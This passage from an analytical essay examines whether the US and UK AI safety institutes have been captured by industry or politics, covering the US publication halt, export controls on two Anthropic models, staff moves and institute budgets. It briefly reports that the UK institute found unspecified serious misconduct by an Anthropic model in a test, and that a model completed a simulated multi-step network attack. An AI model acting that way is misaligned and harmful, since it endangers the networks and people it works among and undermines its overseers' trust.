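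The institute still publishes some work. In July it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also issues guidance, including a draft on how to measure the extra help that AI gives its users, which is open for comment until February 2027.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory ban

The executive order of June 2, 2026, which preceded the halt, invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced AI models up to 30 days before a wider release. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for a classified test of cyber capabilities. These agencies also decide which AI models are advanced enough to count,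 and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law to require a license for the public distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The government cited national security. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The department agreed to lift the controls on about July 1 (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

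The institute had little to do with this. Transformer reports that its staff seem to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but that the decision came out of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The institute also played little part when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

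*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A voluntary order doesn't force a developer to take part, but a government that has blocked one release can block another. Suppose a new AI model earns its developer $10 million a day. Early access would delay its release by five days and cost $50 million, while a 100-day ban would cost $1 billion. If cooperating lowers the chance of such a ban from 10% to 4%, it reduces the developer's expected loss from a ban by $60 million. That is more than the delay costs, so the developer will volunteer.

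A formal license would at least come with published criteria. Companies that don't know the criteria have more reason to cultivate the officials who apply them. The White House finalized its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it had not released the text. Five Democratic senators had asked the administration in early August to explain its policy on limiting access to AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

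### The British institute

Britain's institute has been much more stable than the American one, although it changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in 2025. The AP puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. Transformer estimates that the American institute has about $15 million for 2026, counting half of a two-year government loan, and that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

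Like its American counterpart, the British institute can't compel developers and depends on voluntary access, but it has more influence within its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Close ties to political leaders and intelligence agencies therefore don't necessarily silence an institute.

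The institute has published findings that a developer might have preferred to keep quiet. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes its tests of an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and, in 3 of 10 attempts, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no earlier model had done. In October 2026 the institute also reported serious misconduct by an Anthropic model in one of its tests, a disclosure that is hard to reconcile with simple capture.

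The hacking results are weaker evidence of the institute's independence. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws, so the institute was confirming the company's own claim, and a high score can even be good advertising.

The British institute's access may also depend on the US government. Conner asks whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing AI models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose access to the most important AI models without any developer refusing it.

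### Staff moves and the charge about effective altruism

Both institutes recruit from the companies they test. Paul Christiano, the American institute's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. At the British institute, Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, recruited to lead its research, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The British institute is part of a government department, so its staff are subject to the general civil service rules on jobs taken after leaving, which can delay a move or temporarily forbid lobbying.

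Christiano's case comes closest to the revolving door. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation by September 2026. As in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the appointment is public, so other testers can see that such a move is possible. But nothing published suggests that he was lenient toward OpenAI, and his expertise is an obvious reason to want him. The study of patent examiners could detect favoritism because it covered more than a million applications, far more data than two institutes testing a few dozen AI models will ever produce.

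Curi also reports that, according to critics, some evaluators outside government, including people at the nonprofit METR, are too close to AI companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Christiano, and an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR.

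METR replies that it takes no funding from the leading AI developers and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

The complaint combines suspicions of two opposite biases. Someone who hopes to work for a developer, or is married to someone on its foundation's board, might understate a danger, while someone who joined a movement because of its concern about AI might overstate one. The same person could have both biases, but they would produce different errors, so a critic should say which findings were too soft or too harsh. METR's reply about funding doesn't fully address either bias, since friendship and shared beliefs don't require payment. A second evaluator with a different background could repeat the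 disputed tests.

Some of the reporting has the same problem. Transformer, which supplied many of the details about the American institute's troubles, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Its account of Burns's dismissal agrees with Khanna's letter, but the letter cites Transformer among its sources, so the two aren't fully independent.

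### How the predictions fare

**1. The prediction that capture becomes more likely once test results decide releases is untested.** Neither institute's findings decide whether a developer may release an AI model. When the US government blocked Anthropic's models, the US institute's tests seem to have counted for little, so a developer would have gained little by influencing the testers. Business leaders instead tried to influence the people around the president. This fits the idea that interest groups try to influence whoever makes the decision, but it doesn't show how the institute would behave with more power.

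**2. The prediction that the risk is greater when developers are few and well organized is untested.** Both institutes deal with the same companies, so the number of developers can't explain why one publishes and the other doesn't. A proper test would need an institute that oversees an industry with more companies. The developers also aren't as well organized as the prediction assumes. A White House official complained to Curi that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything."

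**3. Voluntary access leads to softer findings.** This prediction looks doubtful in Britain and is untested in the United States. Anthropic didn't cut off the British institute's access after the institute reported on Mythos Preview, and the company's documentation for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists several vulnerabilities that the institute found. This is only mildly reassuring, because if one frank report in ten led a developer to withdraw access, the other nine would still be followed by continued access. Developers also choose what to publish in their documentation, so the institute may have found worse problems that it reported only in private.

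The previous section suggested comparing reports on open-weight models, which the institutes can test without the developer's permission, with reports on closed ones. The American institute's recent public evaluations have covered Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek (September 2025 and May 2026) and Moonshot (July 2026). Rivalry with China could explain any harshness in these reports, so the British institute's reports offer a better comparison. That institute has published hacking results for Anthropic's closed model, as well as results for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It should be possible to compare how bluntly it describes similar abilities in the two groups.

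**4. Small budgets lead institutes to rely on developers' own tests (partly supported).** The documentation for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two models credits the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American one with finding none. The American institute, which has the smaller budget, apparently finds less, though it might also pass on findings through channels that developers don't mention. There is no direct evidence that it copies developers' conclusions. It worked with the British institute on Kimi K3, an alternative to relying on developers that Agrell and Gautier's model leaves out.

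**5. Groups that want findings published must act as watchdogs.** The record supports this prediction, though the watchdogs have achieved little. Legislators from both parties protested. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked in June that the institute be allowed to publish as much as possible, and Khanna, a Democrat, asked in August why officials had blocked its reports. The institute still wasn't publishing its research in November. Both men also emphasized reports on Chinese AI models, and Khanna was particularly concerned that the institute had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The institute could relieve much of this pressure without releasing anything critical of an American developer.

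**6. Governments will prefer fixed thresholds to expert judgment.** The record is mixed. State laws that apply only to large developers fit the prediction, but the federal government has mostly done the opposite. Its order sets a threshold for "covered" models, but three agencies choose that threshold with the help of classified tests. The export controls named two products of a single company, a highly discretionary form of regulation. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress limits an agency's discretion because it distrusts the agency, whereas the White House took the discretion for itself.

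### Industry influence, politics, reputation or money?

The publication halt is the most suspicious event in the American record, and a political override is the best explanation for it. Officials outside the institute reportedly ordered the halt, and it began within about a week of an executive order that moved responsibility to other agencies. Burns's dismissal also looks political, because the reported objection was to one company. If the White House had been worried about conflicts of interest in general, it would have had as much reason to remove Christiano, who came from OpenAI.

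The security reason is a serious one, because a detailed report on an AI model's hacking skills could help attackers, but it explains some of the facts badly. In July the institute published a study of those skills in a Chinese model that anyone would soon be able to download. The British institute had already published similar results for Mythos Preview. Officials had also described the halt as a pause while the government carried out the order. The framework was finished in August, but the institute still wasn't publishing in November.

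An override can itself result from industry influence. The companies have ample access to the White House, and they benefit from silence about the dangers of American AI models. But no published evidence shows that a developer asked for the halt, and the government also hurt the two leading developers by forcing Anthropic to withdraw its models for more than two weeks and delaying OpenAI's. A rival might have gained from the action against Anthropic, and the business leaders involved in that dispute may have had interests of their own. Capture by part of the industry is therefore possible but unproven.

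OpenAI publicly called for a stronger institute with more government funding a week before the news of the halt. This counts somewhat against the idea that developers wanted to cripple the institute, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted critical reports about its own products. A company may want a competent tester that warns it of problems privately, or may prefer one familiar federal agency to several unfamiliar ones. The railroads defended the Interstate Commerce Commission for decades because it was useful to them.

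Concern for reputation explains the British institute's behavior better than the American one's. An institute that never approved an AI model loses nothing by finding a danger in it, and a striking discovery helps to justify its budget. British frankness may therefore reflect self-interest as well as public spirit. By the same reasoning, the American institute would have wanted to publish too, which is another reason to think its silence has a different cause. The White House also has a reputation to protect, since reports of dangerous AI models would embarrass an administration that has asked the industry to regulate itself.

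Britain's government also has less at stake, because most of the leading developers are American and a harsh report from the British institute does less damage to British industry. If the institute were as blunt about a British company that the government hoped would become a world leader, that would be much stronger evidence of independence.

Lack of money explains why the American institute finds less, but not why it suddenly stopped publishing in June, since its funding didn't collapse then. Its ordinary budget is small compared with what the industry can spend. In just three months of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about three quarters of that budget on federal lobbying. A House bill would establish the institute in law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the appropriations committee's ceiling allows. A separate draft would authorize $100 million. More money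 would buy better tests, but officials could suppress the results as easily as they can now.

The agencies that took over the classified tests may not be any stronger. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. Some legislators have discussed moving the institute to another department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The departments they mention are also under the president's control, so a move would address that conflict but not the risk of another override.

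### Records that would settle the matter

The access agreements would show what developers can do about findings they dislike. If an agreement lets a company delay or veto a report, the prediction about voluntary access becomes much more plausible. If it guarantees the institute the right to publish, a missing report needs another explanation. The deleted web pages wouldn't be enough to settle this, because they may never have included the relevant clauses.

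Unpublished findings would be even more useful. Investigators could compare the American institute's internal drafts from before and after June 2026, and check who asked for changes. If the testers kept recording serious dangers and reported them to the White House, they weren't captured, regardless of what was made public. If the drafts became milder, investigators should check whether this happened only for developers whose cooperation the institute needed. They could also compare the British institute's private reports to developers with its public ones to see what it leaves out.

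Records of job offers and recusals would help to test whether the revolving door makes officials lenient. The date when an official first discussed a job matters more than the date when the official took it, because any leniency would come between the two. Even an official who turned an offer down could have been influenced by it.

Finally, the messages and meeting records of the officials who ordered the halt and the export controls would help distinguish capture from an ordinary override. A request from a developer shortly before either decision would be evidence of industry influence, especially if officials adopted the company's reasons or wording. If the records showed only security briefings and a quarrel between departments, the case for capture would be weak. Congress could demand these documents, and the letters from Budd and Khanna suggest that members of both parties have some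 interest in doing so.
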